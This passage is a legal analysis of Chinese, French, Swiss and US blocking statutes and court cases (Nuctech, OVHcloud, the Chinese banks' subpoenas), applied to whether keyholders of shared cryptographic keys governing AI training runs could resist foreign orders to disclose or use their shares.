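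According to CTILS, an announcement alone does not lead to administrative penalties. If someone still complies with the foreign measure, the authorities can first summon them for an interview and order them to correct their conduct. The ministry can then issue a prohibition order requiring named people or organisations to stop. Those who disobey the order risk fines, exclusion from government contracts, and restrictions on trade, on sending data abroad and on entering or leaving China. The decree also allows prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. The ministry had not publicly issued any prohibition order when CMS wrote, after the second announcement in August 2026.

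Chinese citizens and organisations may also sue anyone who harms them by complying with an unlawful foreign measure, and ask a Chinese court to stop the conduct and award damages. China Daily reports that government authorities will guide and support these claims. If a keyholder obeyed a foreign order to block a Chinese laboratory's training run, the laboratory might therefore sue for its losses even if the ministry had never issued a prohibition order.

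The Chinese government can also put foreigners who promote or take part in an unlawful measure on a Malicious Entity List. It may then refuse them visas, freeze or confiscate their property in China, and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. CTILS expects the list to be used mostly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, and rarely against commercial firms. A foreign professor who serves as a keyholder could therefore be an easier target than the data centre. But the list may matter little to someone who has no property in China and no plans to go there.

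### The announcements on Nuctech and JD.com

The ministry first used the decree on 15 May 2026, a month after the Nuctech hearing. In Announcement No. 5 (given in English in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*, 2026), it found that the EU's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities in the Nuctech case was improper and forbade anyone to carry out or assist the EU's measures. The ministry's spokesperson objected to "broad and unnecessary" demands for information located in China.

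China's Ministry of Commerce also complained that the EU had compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and asked them for large amounts of unrelated information. The Commission suspected that Nuctech had received cheap loans on terms influenced by government policy, so the information it wanted could have revealed how the Chinese state supports its companies. China therefore had reasons to block the investigation besides any concern for Nuctech. A keyholder could not count on the same help if its refusal did not serve such an interest.

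The announcement came too late to protect any data Nuctech had already handed over, but it may strengthen the company's position in later disputes. The subsidiaries can now cite a formal prohibition that covers them even in Europe, which answers one of the General Court's objections. But a court could still ask whether they had applied for consent under the decree, and could hold that only EU law matters. Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, expects the Commission to ignore the announcement, because EU law has no defence of foreign sovereign compulsion.

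The Commission can also manage without the missing evidence. Geopolitechs describes an investigation of coated paper in 2010 and 2011, in which Chinese banks withheld loan records as confidential. The Commission substituted much higher interest rates from elsewhere, including rates for lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the Chinese producers had received large subsidies. The producers challenged the decision in the EU courts and lost. An investigator can fill a gap in the records by assuming the worst, but a state cannot replace a missing key share that way. Because a keyholder's refusal can stop the machines, the state has more reason to keep pressing a keyholder than the Commission had to keep pressing the banks.

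The second determination, Announcement No. 8 of 19 August 2026, concerned the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The Commission was investigating JD.com's planned takeover of Ceconomy, a German electronics retailer, under the same Regulation. Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who again objected to demands on Chinese banks. CMS points out that the announcement neither disputes the EU's right to review the takeover nor specifies which requests for information are unlawful. A bank that receives a questionnaire from the Commission therefore has to work out for itself which questions it may answer, or ask the ministry.

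On 31 July, weeks before that announcement, the EU accused Temu, a Chinese-owned online retailer, of failing to hand over information during an inspection, according to Euronews' *Temu accused of obstructing EU inspection in Ireland* (2026). It is unclear whether Temu relied on Chinese law. Neither of the ministry's two announcements concerns the company, so there is no basis for counting this as a third use of the decree.

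### Key shares and orders to use them

Article 36 would probably cover a key share stored in mainland China. The Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", which seems to include a share on a hardware token or a sheet of paper. Unlike Article 48 of the GDPR, Article 36 also covers non-personal data. It binds individuals too, whereas Article 32 of the EU Data Act binds only cloud providers. An engineer who keeps a share in Shenzhen would therefore have a legal ground for refusing to give it to an American court, while an engineer in Tallinn would not.

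But her protection depends on where she keeps the share. If she takes the token to Singapore, the share is no longer stored in the mainland and Article 36 does not apply. A share kept in Hong Kong probably falls outside it as well, since the law refers to "mainland territory". Her protection also depends on who would receive the share. Nuctech's subsidiaries assumed that the Commission was a law enforcement body for this purpose, but it is less certain that a foreign intelligence agency would be one.

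An order to use the share is different, because the engineer can obey it without disclosing the share. When she approves a training run by signing a message, she creates new data and sends it to the data centre, while the share stays on her token. Article 36 forbids her only to provide stored data to a foreign court or law enforcement body. It might apply if the system collected the shares on one machine that a foreign authority controlled, because her approval would then give the authority her share. Article 36 could not help her against a foreign court's order to withhold approval, because she would disclose nothing by obeying.

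Decree 835 could cover all of these orders, because it applies to foreign measures of every kind. CTILS lists refusing transactions, stopping supplies and disclosing data as examples of conduct that might count as carrying out such a measure. The ministry could therefore forbid a keyholder to obey a foreign order to approve a run or to refuse one. The Commerce Ministry's older blocking rules, which it used for its May 2026 order on oil refineries, would apply first if the foreign state was trying to restrict ordinary trade between a Chinese party and someone in a third country.

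Unlike Article 36, the decree forbids compliance with a particular foreign measure only after the government has acted. In the JD.com case, the ministry made its determination about three months after the Commission announced its investigation in May. A court can impose daily fines for much of that time, and the engineer would have to decide whether to hold out without knowing if the ministry would ever support her. Once the ministry issued an announcement, she could not lawfully comply without its consent, even if she thought the foreign order was right.

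The broad definition of data also exposes her to her own government. If her share is data, the security services can require her to hand it over under Article 35 and then use it to approve runs without her. With a threshold of three out of five, the Chinese government would still need two more shares to start a run alone. It would also need three shares in total to block one, since any three of the other keyholders could otherwise proceed.

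## The French law of 1968 and the Canadian order to OVHcloud

France has banned people from giving evidence directly to foreign authorities for much longer than China has, but has hardly ever enforced the ban. In September 2025 an Ontario judge pointed to the lack of enforcement when she ordered OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to give Canadian police its customers' data. Canada has since brought criminal charges against the company, although France had offered to obtain the data for the police.

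### What the law forbids

Law 68-678 of 26 July 1968 at first covered only information about carriage by sea. France widened it in 1980, partly to stop American litigants from making sweeping pretrial demands for French companies' documents. The law now contains two bans, which the English judgment *Thomas John Joshua & Ors v Renault SA & Ors* (Cockerill, 2024) sets out in translation.

Article 1 binds French nationals, people who habitually live in France, and anyone who represents or works for an organisation established there. They may not give a foreign public authority economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could damage France's sovereignty, security, public order or essential economic interests. The ban applies "in any place whatsoever", so it still binds French citizens who move abroad.

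Article 1 bis, which dates from 1980, forbids anyone to request, search for or communicate the same kinds of information for use as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, even if doing so would not harm France. Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni, three lawyers in Paris, pointed out in the *Law Gazette* in 2026 that a foreign lawyer who asks a French company for documents may therefore be breaking the law too.

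Both bans are subject to treaties, so a French company can, for example, lawfully produce documents for an English lawsuit through the Hague Evidence Convention. The firm of Rouhette and his colleagues, which represented Renault before Cockerill, prefers to see the law as a "channelling mechanism" that sends foreign requests through the proper procedure.

Individuals who breach either article risk up to six months in prison or a fine of €18,000, and companies risk a fine of €90,000 for each breach. One of the French lawyers who gave evidence to Cockerill called the fines derisory. A bill put to the National Assembly on 3 March 2026 would raise the maximum for companies to €5 million or 10% of turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €500 million, 10% would be €50 million, more than 500 times the present maximum.

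### The 2022 reform and the only known conviction

Anyone who receives a foreign request covered by the law must report it to the government without delay. A decree of February 2022 made the Service de l'information stratégique et de la sécurité économiques (SISSE), an office of the economy ministry, responsible for these reports. SISSE has a month to say whether the law applies. Its opinions on Article 1 are binding, but those on Article 1 bis are not. It must report any breach it discovers to the public prosecutor, who decides whether to bring a case.

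The government intends companies to show these opinions to the foreign authority, according to its March 2026 reply to Bastien Lachaud's parliamentary question, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. SISSE can also ask a liaison magistrate to explain the law to foreign officials, or use diplomatic channels. Companies referred 38 cases to SISSE in 2022.

The reform did not change the fines, although a 2019 report to the National Assembly had recommended much higher ones. It also seems to have produced no convictions. The only reported conviction is still *Christopher X*, from 2007. California's insurance commissioner had sued a French company over its purchase of an American insurer and was seeking documents through the Hague Convention. Meanwhile, a French lawyer working with the commissioner's lawyer used deception to get information about the company's board from a former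 director. The company complained, and the French lawyer was fined €10,000. No court had ordered him to obtain the information, so his case is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who obeyed a foreign judge.

The French lawyers on both sides of the Renault case agreed in 2024 that this was the only reported conviction, and no later one appears to be public. Rouhette and colleagues caution that French criminal investigations are secret, so some may be under way. Cockerill accepted that there could be undisclosed investigations but thought it very unlikely that a charge or conviction had gone unreported.

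### How English and American judges assess the risk

French companies hoped the reform would persuade foreign courts to take the law more seriously. Renault and Peugeot-Citroën tested this in England, where more than 145,000 people were suing them over diesel emissions. The companies asked to disclose their documents only through a commissioner appointed under the Hague Convention. They argued that their evidence of a risk of prosecution was much stronger than that of defendants in earlier cases. SISSE had written that direct disclosure would be an offence that it would have to report. In May 2024 the Paris prosecutor summoned Renault's general counsel and a lawyer from Peugeot-Citroën.

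Cockerill found the evidence about as strong as in the earlier cases and saw no real risk of prosecution. She agreed that direct disclosure would breach Article 1 bis, but under English law the question was whether anyone would be prosecuted for it. She wrote that the law before 2022 could fairly be called "an empty vessel". The reform had changed ministers' attitude, but she saw no sign that it had changed prosecutors' practice. The summonses did not persuade her, because the companies had disclosed nothing yet and their own lawyers had asked to meet the prosecutor a few days earlier. She also gave SISSE's letters little weight, partly because the companies had asked it "questions expecting the answer no". A keyholder who wants a foreign court to respect an official opinion should therefore describe the foreign order fairly when requesting that opinion.

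Cockerill also relied on comity, expecting French prosecutors to respect a reasonable English order and not to punish anyone for obeying it. Rouhette and colleagues reply that comity should have led her to respect the French law. Cockerill's argument is a problem for any home state, because foreign judges will usually consider their own orders reasonable and can then infer that obeying them won't lead to prosecution.

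French officials have sometimes weakened their own position. In a case that reached the English Court of Appeal in 2013, a judge had tried to obtain documents from France through the EU's equivalent of the Convention. The French justice ministry refused, partly because the judge could order the company to produce them. The ministry considered it an abuse to use the cooperation procedure just to avoid the blocking statute.

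American courts have been similarly sceptical since *Aérospatiale*, which concerned the same French law. In January 2026 New York's Appellate Division, First Department, held in *EPAC Tech. LTD v Interforum S.A* (2026) that the 2022 reform clarified companies' reporting duties without increasing the risk of prosecution. The court also complained that SISSE's letters did not identify which French interests the particular documents would affect.

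Some judges have been more receptive. A California court ordered the use of the Convention in *Pitt v Jolie* in March 2024, and according to Cockerill the French authorities' warning particularly influenced the court. Scotland's Court of Session authorised disclosure through the Convention in March 2025. An official opinion can evidently persuade a judge to change the procedure, at least where the judge still expects to get the documents.

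### The production order and the Ontario ruling

OVHcloud's parent company is in Roubaix, France, and a separate subsidiary in Montreal runs its Canadian operations, including two data centres. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order against both companies at the request of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), for a national security investigation. The RCMP wanted subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the United Kingdom and Australia, but did not ask for the content of any communications.

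The subsidiary replied that its parent held the data. The parent denied operating in Canada and said French law forbade it to comply. According to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*, SISSE wrote in May 2024, and in more detail in January 2025, that giving the data directly to the RCMP would be illegal. On 21 February 2025 the French justice ministry offered "accelerated processing" if Canada made its request through official channels. OVHcloud had already preserved the data so it would be ready to hand over. The police and prosecutors still insisted on direct disclosure.

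On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies and gave them until 27 October to comply. The Canadian lawyer Fraser goes through her reasons in *What digital sovereignty?* (2025).

She first found grounds for treating the subsidiary as having "possession or control" of the data, because it had previously given police subscriber information for an address hosted in Germany and was able to have data preserved. She also held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because OVHcloud operated data centres there and its website presented the group as one global business. She relied on earlier Canadian decisions, especially *Brecknell* (2018), in which British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed a production order against the American website Craigslist.

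Canada's Criminal Code lets a judge cancel or vary a production order if the data is "otherwise protected from disclosure by law". Perkins-McVey accepted the French authorities' statement that their law applied. But France had rarely enforced it, courts elsewhere had treated it as an "empty vessel", and she saw no "real risk" of prosecution. She considered the treaty route optional and potentially slow, so the police could use a production order instead. She also held that the national security interest outweighed comity.

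### The case against the ruling and the case for it

Fraser, who advises companies on police demands, thinks the court should never have claimed authority over the parent. Canadian law applies abroad only if Parliament clearly says so, and the Criminal Code provides only that production orders have effect "throughout Canada". Fraser argues that the appeal court in *Brecknell* invented the idea of virtual presence. In that case, Craigslist had told the police that it would comply if they got an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent explicitly rejected Canadian jurisdiction.

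He also objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent, whatever the group's marketing suggests. The earlier help with the German address showed only that the rest of the group was willing to cooperate when no blocking law prevented it. He warns that if courts treat such help as proof of control, Canadian subsidiaries will be wise to stop giving it.

Fraser argues that a company must obey a statute, such as the French law, even if prosecutors seldom enforce it. Canada would object if a French or Chinese court ordered a company in Toronto to break Canadian law, but this ruling will make that objection harder to make. He considers the Canadian order unnecessary because France had promised to supply the data quickly.

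There is still a good case for the ruling. Fraser accepts that a court can order a person within its jurisdiction to produce records that the person controls, wherever they are stored, and OVHcloud does substantial business in Canada. If storing records abroad were enough to defeat a production order, companies and suspects could choose which police forces could obtain their records. The president of the EU General Court made much the same point about Nuctech's mailboxes. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* reports that the court had also approved an order requiring Snapchat to produce data that was stored in California and inaccessible from Canada. The facts also supported Perkins-McVey on the risk of prosecution, since there had been one reported conviction in 57 years.

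The ruling is harder to defend as necessary. The French justice ministry had promised to hurry, and seven months passed between its offer and the ruling, so the police might well have had the data through the treaty before the judge decided. They may have preferred not to tell another government about a national security investigation, or wanted to establish that they did not need its help, but neither reason would mean the treaty route was too slow.

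### The charges and the French offer

OVHcloud's lawyers asked Ontario's Superior Court in late October 2025 to review the decision and suspend the order in the meantime. They argued that the companies would otherwise have to choose which country's law to break. No decision on the review appears to be public.

On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the production order and with obstructing justice. The companies intend to contest the charges. They maintain that each subsidiary is legally independent and that Canada should use the mutual legal assistance treaty, under which France would process a request "within a matter of weeks". More than two years after the original order, the police do not seem to have obtained the data from OVHcloud.

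France's law gave the company a reason to refuse, but it did not persuade the Canadian judge or prevent the charges. Perkins-McVey's reasoning implies that the ban would have carried more weight if France had enforced it. But enforcing it would have required France to punish French companies for obeying foreign courts, even though the law was meant to protect them. Larger fines alone, such as those in the 2026 bill, might not persuade a judge who doubts that prosecutors will seek them.

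France did not try to keep the data from Canada. If Canada had made a treaty request, French authorities would have reviewed it and then obtained a French order requiring OVHcloud to produce the data. In civil cases, according to Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025), the justice ministry may consult SISSE about a sensitive request before a French judge carries it out. In some civil cases the ministry has shortened a foreign court's list of documents because they were not closely enough connected to the lawsuit. But if the French authorities approve a request, the company cannot use the blocking statute to refuse it. Canada could obtain a key share from a keyholder in Lyon in the same way, if France agreed and had the power to compel its disclosure.

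The EU may have more influence over Canada than the French law has had. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) describes a leaked draft in which Canada seeks "associated country status" under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which could let Canadian providers compete for some sensitive public contracts in Europe. To qualify, a country must not have measures that let it control a cloud provider in ways that conflict with European limits on foreign access to data. The order to OVHcloud looks like the kind of measure the EU might object to. If so, Canada would have a commercial reason to use the treaty, whether or not France prosecuted anyone.

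### Whether the law covers a key share

Suppose an engineer in Lyon holds one of five key shares for a data centre, and a foreign authority demands her share. Article 1 bis would help her only if the authority wanted the share for evidence. It might apply if a court needed the share to decrypt records for a trial, because she would be supplying technical information to help establish evidence. It would more clearly apply if the authority demanded a log of past approvals. It would not apply if a government wanted the share to start a training run, because the government would not be gathering evidence.

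Article 1 is more promising because it has no such limit. A key share is probably technical information, and giving a foreign government partial control of a powerful AI system could well threaten French security. The engineer could ask SISSE for an opinion, which would be binding for this article and should arrive within a month. However, the opinion would depend on French interests, so SISSE might see a serious threat if the data centre were in France but none if it were in Texas.

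Unlike China's ban, Article 1 applies wherever she keeps the share. If she took her token to Montreal, French law would still forbid her to give it to the RCMP when disclosure would harm France. But a Canadian court could then punish her in person for refusing, and French law would be less able to protect her there than in France.

Neither article covers an order to use the share, because the engineer, like her counterpart in Shenzhen, could obey without disclosing it. Her approval would not be evidence, and a privately owned data centre is not a foreign public authority. If a foreign government ran the data centre, she could argue that her approval was technical information covered by Article 1, though that would stretch a law about disclosure. An order to withhold approval also falls outside both articles.

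The Ontario ruling also matters when choosing keyholders. Suppose one charity held all five shares through branches in five countries, with a single website and a shared legal team. A Canadian judge who followed Perkins-McVey's reasoning might decide that the Canadian branch controlled the other branches' shares, particularly if it had previously given their records to the police. One order could then cover enough shares to meet a threshold of three. A court would find it much harder to treat five unrelated organisations as one.

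## US courts and the three Chinese banks

American judges have been deciding cases like OVHcloud's since at least the 1950s. They distinguish ordering someone to produce documents from punishing that person for failing to. A foreign ban on disclosure rarely stops an American court from making the order, but it can affect the punishment.

### Rogers and the deliberate choice of a secrecy law

The distinction comes from *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). During the Second World War, the United States seized cash and shares worth more than $100 million that it believed belonged to the German company I.G. Farben. A Swiss holding company sued in 1948 to recover them, claiming to be the real owner. To find out who controlled the holding company, the American government demanded the records of the holding company's Swiss bank. Disclosing them would have been a crime in Switzerland, and the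 Swiss federal attorney formally confiscated the records but left them at the bank.

The company spent years trying to comply. It obtained waivers from the bank's customers and permission from the Swiss government, and eventually released more than 190,000 documents. It also proposed, with Swiss approval, that a neutral expert search the remaining files. The trial judge dismissed its lawsuit anyway because the production was incomplete.

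The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge could order production but should not have dismissed the case. The company was in the best position to plead with its own government, and a contrary rule would have encouraged people to hold American assets through firms in countries with secrecy laws. But the company had not been at fault, and fear of prosecution, even under a foreign law, was "a weighty excuse for nonproduction".

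The Court gave little weight to the confiscation because the records had never left the bank. It suggested it might have viewed the matter differently if an outsider had actually taken them without the company's complicity. If a home state took custody of a key share, as Canada might be able to do, the keyholder could therefore have a better excuse than if the state only forbade disclosure.

The American government had also accused the company of conspiring to move ownership to Switzerland in order to exploit its secrecy laws. If so, the company had "deliberately courted legal impediments" to production. The lower courts had not found this, but the Court let the government try to prove it when the case returned to the trial judge. The Court said proof would have a "vital bearing" on whether dismissal was justified.

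An organisation that recruits a keyholder in Lyon because of the French blocking statute would be open to the same accusation. If it wrote in its planning documents that it chose France to keep the share from American courts, a judge could decide that it had created its own conflict of laws. Other reasons for the choice, such as the keyholder's expertise, would help. The keyholder herself would be in a stronger position if she already lived in Lyon when the organisation approached her, because she would not have moved there for the statute's protection. But the organisation is more likely than she is to have American assets that a court can reach.

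### The five factors of Aérospatiale

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Aérospatiale* (1987), a lawsuit over a plane crash. The defendants, two aircraft makers owned by the French state, wanted the plaintiffs to seek evidence through the Hague Convention first. The Court refused to make that a general rule, partly because it thought companies that chose to sell aircraft in America should face the same demands as their American competitors.

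The French blocking statute did not change the result. The Court held that such a law matters only to the extent that its terms and enforcement show a state's interest in keeping "specific kinds of material" secret. A law written to protect key shares, particularly one the state enforced, should therefore carry more weight than a ban on disclosing almost any commercial information.

In a footnote, the Court endorsed the five factors that American judges weigh in comity cases. If an American court demanded a key share from the engineer in Lyon, they might apply as follows:

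1. **The importance of the information.** A share that the authorities need to reach the threshold is important, but a fourth share is not if they already hold three and need only three.
2. **How specific the request is.** A demand for one share could hardly be more specific, which favours the demanding state.
3. **Whether the information originated in the United States.** The engineer benefits if the share was generated in France.
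4. **Other ways of getting it.** She could point to the other four keyholders, though a judge might lose patience if each of them did the same.
5. **Which country's important interests would suffer.** The court would compare the harm to the United States if she refused with the harm to France if she complied.

*Courts Increasingly Demand That Businesses Break the Law* (Sant, 2019) compares the several versions of this test that lower courts have developed. Most courts use the five factors. The federal appeals court in New York has instead weighed the competing national interests, the importance of the documents, the hardship of complying and the good faith of the party resisting. The federal appeals court in California considers the five factors along with hardship and how likely either country's enforcement is to achieve compliance. A keyholder who risks prison at home might therefore do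 better in New York or California than before a judge who considers only the five factors.

### The subpoenas to the banks

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had to weigh a Chinese ban against an investigation into how North Korea pays for its nuclear weapons in *In re Sealed* (2019). US investigators believed that a Chinese company, by then defunct, had been a front for a North Korean state entity. The company had allegedly helped North Korea export hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of coal and other minerals. It relied on correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at US banks so that their customers can make and receive payments in dollars.

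In December 2017 the US government subpoenaed three Chinese banks for the company's records from 2012 to 2017. The court kept their names secret, but the South China Morning Post's *US judge holds three Chinese banks in contempt for refusing to comply* identified them as Bank of Communications, China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. All three said they were not under investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019).

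Two of the banks had American branches and had agreed to the authority of US courts when they opened them. The third had no American branch, only correspondent accounts. It received a subpoena under the Patriot Act of 2001, which lets the attorney general and the treasury secretary demand records related to such accounts, even records kept abroad. It argued that it had too few ties to Washington, D.C. The court held that the relevant ties were those to the United States as a whole, which the bank had not disputed. A foreign bank that served as a keyholder might likewise come within a US court's reach through its dollar accounts. But this investigation concerned the accounts themselves, so an order about an unrelated key share would be harder to justify on that basis.

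### The treaty route

Chinese law forbade the banks to disclose the records except through a mutual legal assistance agreement that China and the United States had signed in 2000. The American government conceded that complying with the subpoenas would break at least that rule. The banks argued that comity required the government to make a request under the agreement before forcing Chinese companies to violate Chinese law in China. China's justice ministry wrote to the trial judge several times, promising to handle any request promptly.

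The trial judge, Beryl Howell, did not trust the promise. The United States had made 50 requests for bank records under the agreement in the previous decade. China had supplied no relevant records in response to 35 of them, and the Americans considered most of its other responses inadequate or late. China had also objected to American sanctions on the front company. France had no such record to overcome when it made a similar promise in the OVHcloud case. American judges will have more reason to insist on a treaty request if the keyholder's home state usually answers such requests, though that state may then obtain the keyholder's share for the Americans itself.

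Howell accepted that the banks had acted in good faith and that the documents came from China, both of which counted against enforcing the subpoenas. But the records were essential to the investigation and the request was specific, and she gave most weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's weapons programme. She considered the risk of punishment in China speculative, because she knew of no state-owned Chinese company that had suffered severely for obeying a foreign court and doubted that China would impose heavy penalties on banks it largely owned.

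The appeals court upheld her decision in July 2019, although it admitted that the case closely resembled a 1987 case in which it had refused to enforce a contempt order. In both cases the banks had acted in good faith and were not themselves under investigation, and the order would have made them break a foreign law on foreign soil. The court reached a different result because the earlier investigation concerned ordinary domestic crime rather than nuclear weapons, and because the investigators then had another promising way to obtain some of the information.

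A dispute over a powerful AI model would probably look more like the later case, because the government would almost certainly say that national security was at stake. In that case, the appeals court was "reluctant to second-guess" the government's national security assessments, even though the government had waited nearly a year before asking a judge to enforce the subpoenas.

### Contempt at $50,000 a day

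When the banks still refused to produce the records, Howell held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. She explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations* that smaller fines "would hardly be felt" by banks worth billions of dollars. She suspended the fines during the appeal but warned that she might increase them later. In December 2018, the D.C. Circuit had upheld a fine of the same size against a company owned by another foreign state. That company had also argued that complying would break its home country's law.

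The banks asked Howell to excuse them because they had acted in good faith. One had collected and preserved the documents and asked the Chinese authorities for permission to release them. She replied that preserving documents was the least a court could expect, and that the banks were disobeying her because they disagreed with her ruling. The appeals court added that intent is irrelevant to civil contempt, which is meant to secure compliance or compensate for noncompliance. A keyholder who acted in good faith could therefore still face daily fines, even though good faith saved the Swiss company's lawsuit in *Rogers*.

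Contempt sanctions for defying a grand jury subpoena must end when the grand jury does. One of the banks asked Judge Howell to suspend its fine until it had exhausted its appeals. She refused, because the bank could then have outlasted the grand jury without paying. A court can also jail an individual for this kind of contempt, and jail would frighten most keyholders more than a fine set for a bank.

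### The threat to a bank's dollar accounts

When a foreign bank defies a Patriot Act subpoena, the American government can impose a stronger penalty by ordering American banks to close the foreign bank's correspondent accounts. The South China Morning Post reported that Shanghai Pudong Development Bank risked losing its access to dollars this way, which could have cost it far more than $50,000 a day. But the newspaper also said that cutting off China's larger banks could disrupt the world economy, so the threat may be more believable against a small bank.

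The Justice Department had not tried to close any of the three banks' accounts by August 2019, according to Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (2019). No public source appears to show whether the banks eventually produced the records or paid any fines.

Congress soon made such subpoenas harder to resist. The third bank had argued that the Patriot Act covered only records related to its American accounts, and that Congress had failed to adopt a broader power the Justice Department proposed in 2016. In January 2021 Congress extended the power to records of any account at a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States (Orrick, *Reaching Overseas*, 2021). The same law limits a foreign bank's ability to resist by citing its home country's secrecy rules. Dorsey & Whitney (2021) argue that Congress did not intend to abandon the traditional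 respect for foreign sovereignty, but acknowledge that the question is open.

The new power concerns bank records, so it would not ordinarily cover a key share. But it shows that a demanding state's legislature can respond to foreign secrecy laws by telling its courts to give them less weight. If keyholders abroad frustrated the American government often enough, Congress might do the same for keys.

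### How often foreign bans fail

Geoffrey Sant, an American lawyer who has litigated one of these disputes, has made the most detailed counts of how US courts treat foreign bans. *Court-Ordered Law Breaking* (Sant 2015) found 56 decisions that applied the five factors to a request for information that foreign law protected. His 2019 update found 70. The table shows how often judges in those 70 decisions found that each factor favoured production.

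| Factor | Decisions favouring production | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 64 of 69 | 93% |
| Specificity | 65 of 69 | 94% |
| Alternative means | 57 of 69 | 83% |
| National interests | 52 of 64 | 81% |
| Origin of the information | Number not given | 11% |

These figures measure how judges assessed each factor, not how often they ordered production, though Sant concludes that they overwhelmingly order it. His totals vary because he left out factors that a judge treated as neutral. He also excluded courts that use the three- or four-factor tests, and his first study left out decisions that discussed fewer than half of the five factors. The second study updates the first, so the two are not independent evidence. Neither study covers the many regulators' demands that companies obey without going to court.

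Sant believes the results show a bias towards American procedure. He contrasts the four factors that require judgment with the origin of the information, which is mostly a matter of fact and usually favours the foreign law. This contrast is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because these disputes nearly always concern documents from abroad, and even a fair judge would find that their origin counted against production. Litigants also have little reason to fight over documents that don't matter, so "importance" would favour production in most cases.

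Some of the individual decisions are more persuasive. One judge ordered a company to break foreign law by producing documents for a trademark claim, although another judge in the same case doubted that the plaintiff could ever prove it. In another case, a Malaysian bank that was not a party to the lawsuit faced a fine of about $900,000 if it released customers' records, and its staff faced up to three years in prison. An American court fined the bank $10,000 a day for refusing. The bank paid the plaintiff $250,000 to settle and never handed over the records. A government that needed a key share to run a powerful AI system would be less likely to accept money instead.

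Requests of this kind have become much more common. Sant found only six in the first 18 years after *Aérospatiale*, while more than 91% of those in his sample came between 2005 and 2017. He thinks litigants have learned to trap their opponents between two countries' laws to force a settlement.

### Rulings on China's data laws

American courts began considering China's Data Security Law within months of its taking effect in September 2021. Most of the early rulings avoided fully comparing American and Chinese interests, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s New Data Security Law in U.S. Discovery Disputes*.

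In *Valsartan* (2021), a pharmaceuticals case, a federal court in New Jersey observed that Article 36 forbids giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement bodies. It held that the ban did not apply because litigants in America exchange documents with each other. A federal court in Illinois adopted the same reasoning in *Philips v. Buan* (2022), a trade secrets dispute, and was also concerned that a different reading would let Chinese judges supervise American lawsuits. The blog calls the argument about document exchange something of a technicality, because the parties would eventually want to show the documents to the judge. The argument would not help a government that demanded a key share for itself, because the keyholder would then be giving data directly to the authorities.

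Other defendants lost for lack of evidence. In *Heng Ren* (2022), a New York appeals court dismissed an expert's warnings about Chinese penalties as speculation. The document predated the Chinese law they cited by more than three years, and the defendants had not shown that China was likely to apply the law to it. A New York judge rejected a similar objection in *CF 125* because the defendants had not shown that Chinese law prohibited the disclosure.

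The Chinese law helped defeat a request in *Juul Labs v. Chou* (2022). Juul, an American maker of e-cigarettes, wanted a forensic examination of the defendants' electronic devices, several of which were in China. The defendants said they could not send the devices abroad without official approval. A federal court in California refused the examination, mainly because it was disproportionate to the needs of the case. The court called the Chinese law "not dispositive" but accepted that it added to the burden. *Juul* is a modest exception to Yeung's finding in 2023 that Chinese defendants had consistently lost. If an American court ordered an engineer in Shenzhen to send over her hardware token, she could cite the case, but a demand for one token would be much narrower than Juul's request.

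### Why compulsion seldom excuses a refusal

A keyholder who pleads foreign sovereign compulsion can lose even if she is likely to face severe punishment at home and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The D.C. Circuit quoted the latest restatement of American law, from 2018, which says only that courts "have discretion to excuse violations" in such cases or to reduce the penalty.

Most defendants fail to show that they are likely to be punished, because home states rarely punish people for obeying foreign courts. Sant points out that officials may be showing mercy to companies caught between two laws, but that judges then cite this leniency as proof that the ban doesn't matter. A keyholder also weakens its case if it didn't ask the authorising body to lift a ban that the body could have lifted. This hurt the Chinese company in *Richmark*.

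The argument has a better record when a foreign state has required conduct on its own territory. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers in 2005 for fixing prices. The manufacturers did not deny it but said that Chinese law had required it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that American judges should give respectful consideration to China's account of its own law but need not accept it as conclusive. A federal appeals court in New York nevertheless ordered the case dismissed in 2021 on grounds of comity, after concluding that the manufacturers could not have obeyed both countries' laws.

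Like the vitamin case, an order to approve a training run concerns what a keyholder does in her own country rather than what documents she discloses. If China's justice ministry had forbidden the engineer in Shenzhen to obey such an order, she could argue that signing would be illegal there. But the manufacturers were defending past conduct, whereas she could still ask the ministry for consent. An American judge would probably expect her to ask before claiming that she had no choice.

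## Swiss Article 271 and the UBS client files

Foreign courts discount blocking statutes partly because home states rarely punish anyone for breaking them. Switzerland has a better record of enforcement, with 35 sanctions imposed under Article 271 of its Criminal Code between 1976 and 2017. The article also forbids certain acts on Swiss soil rather than only the disclosure of documents. For both reasons, it might protect a keyholder better than the French or Chinese bans. Its hardest test came when the United States demanded the names of Americans with accounts at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank.

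### What Article 271 forbids

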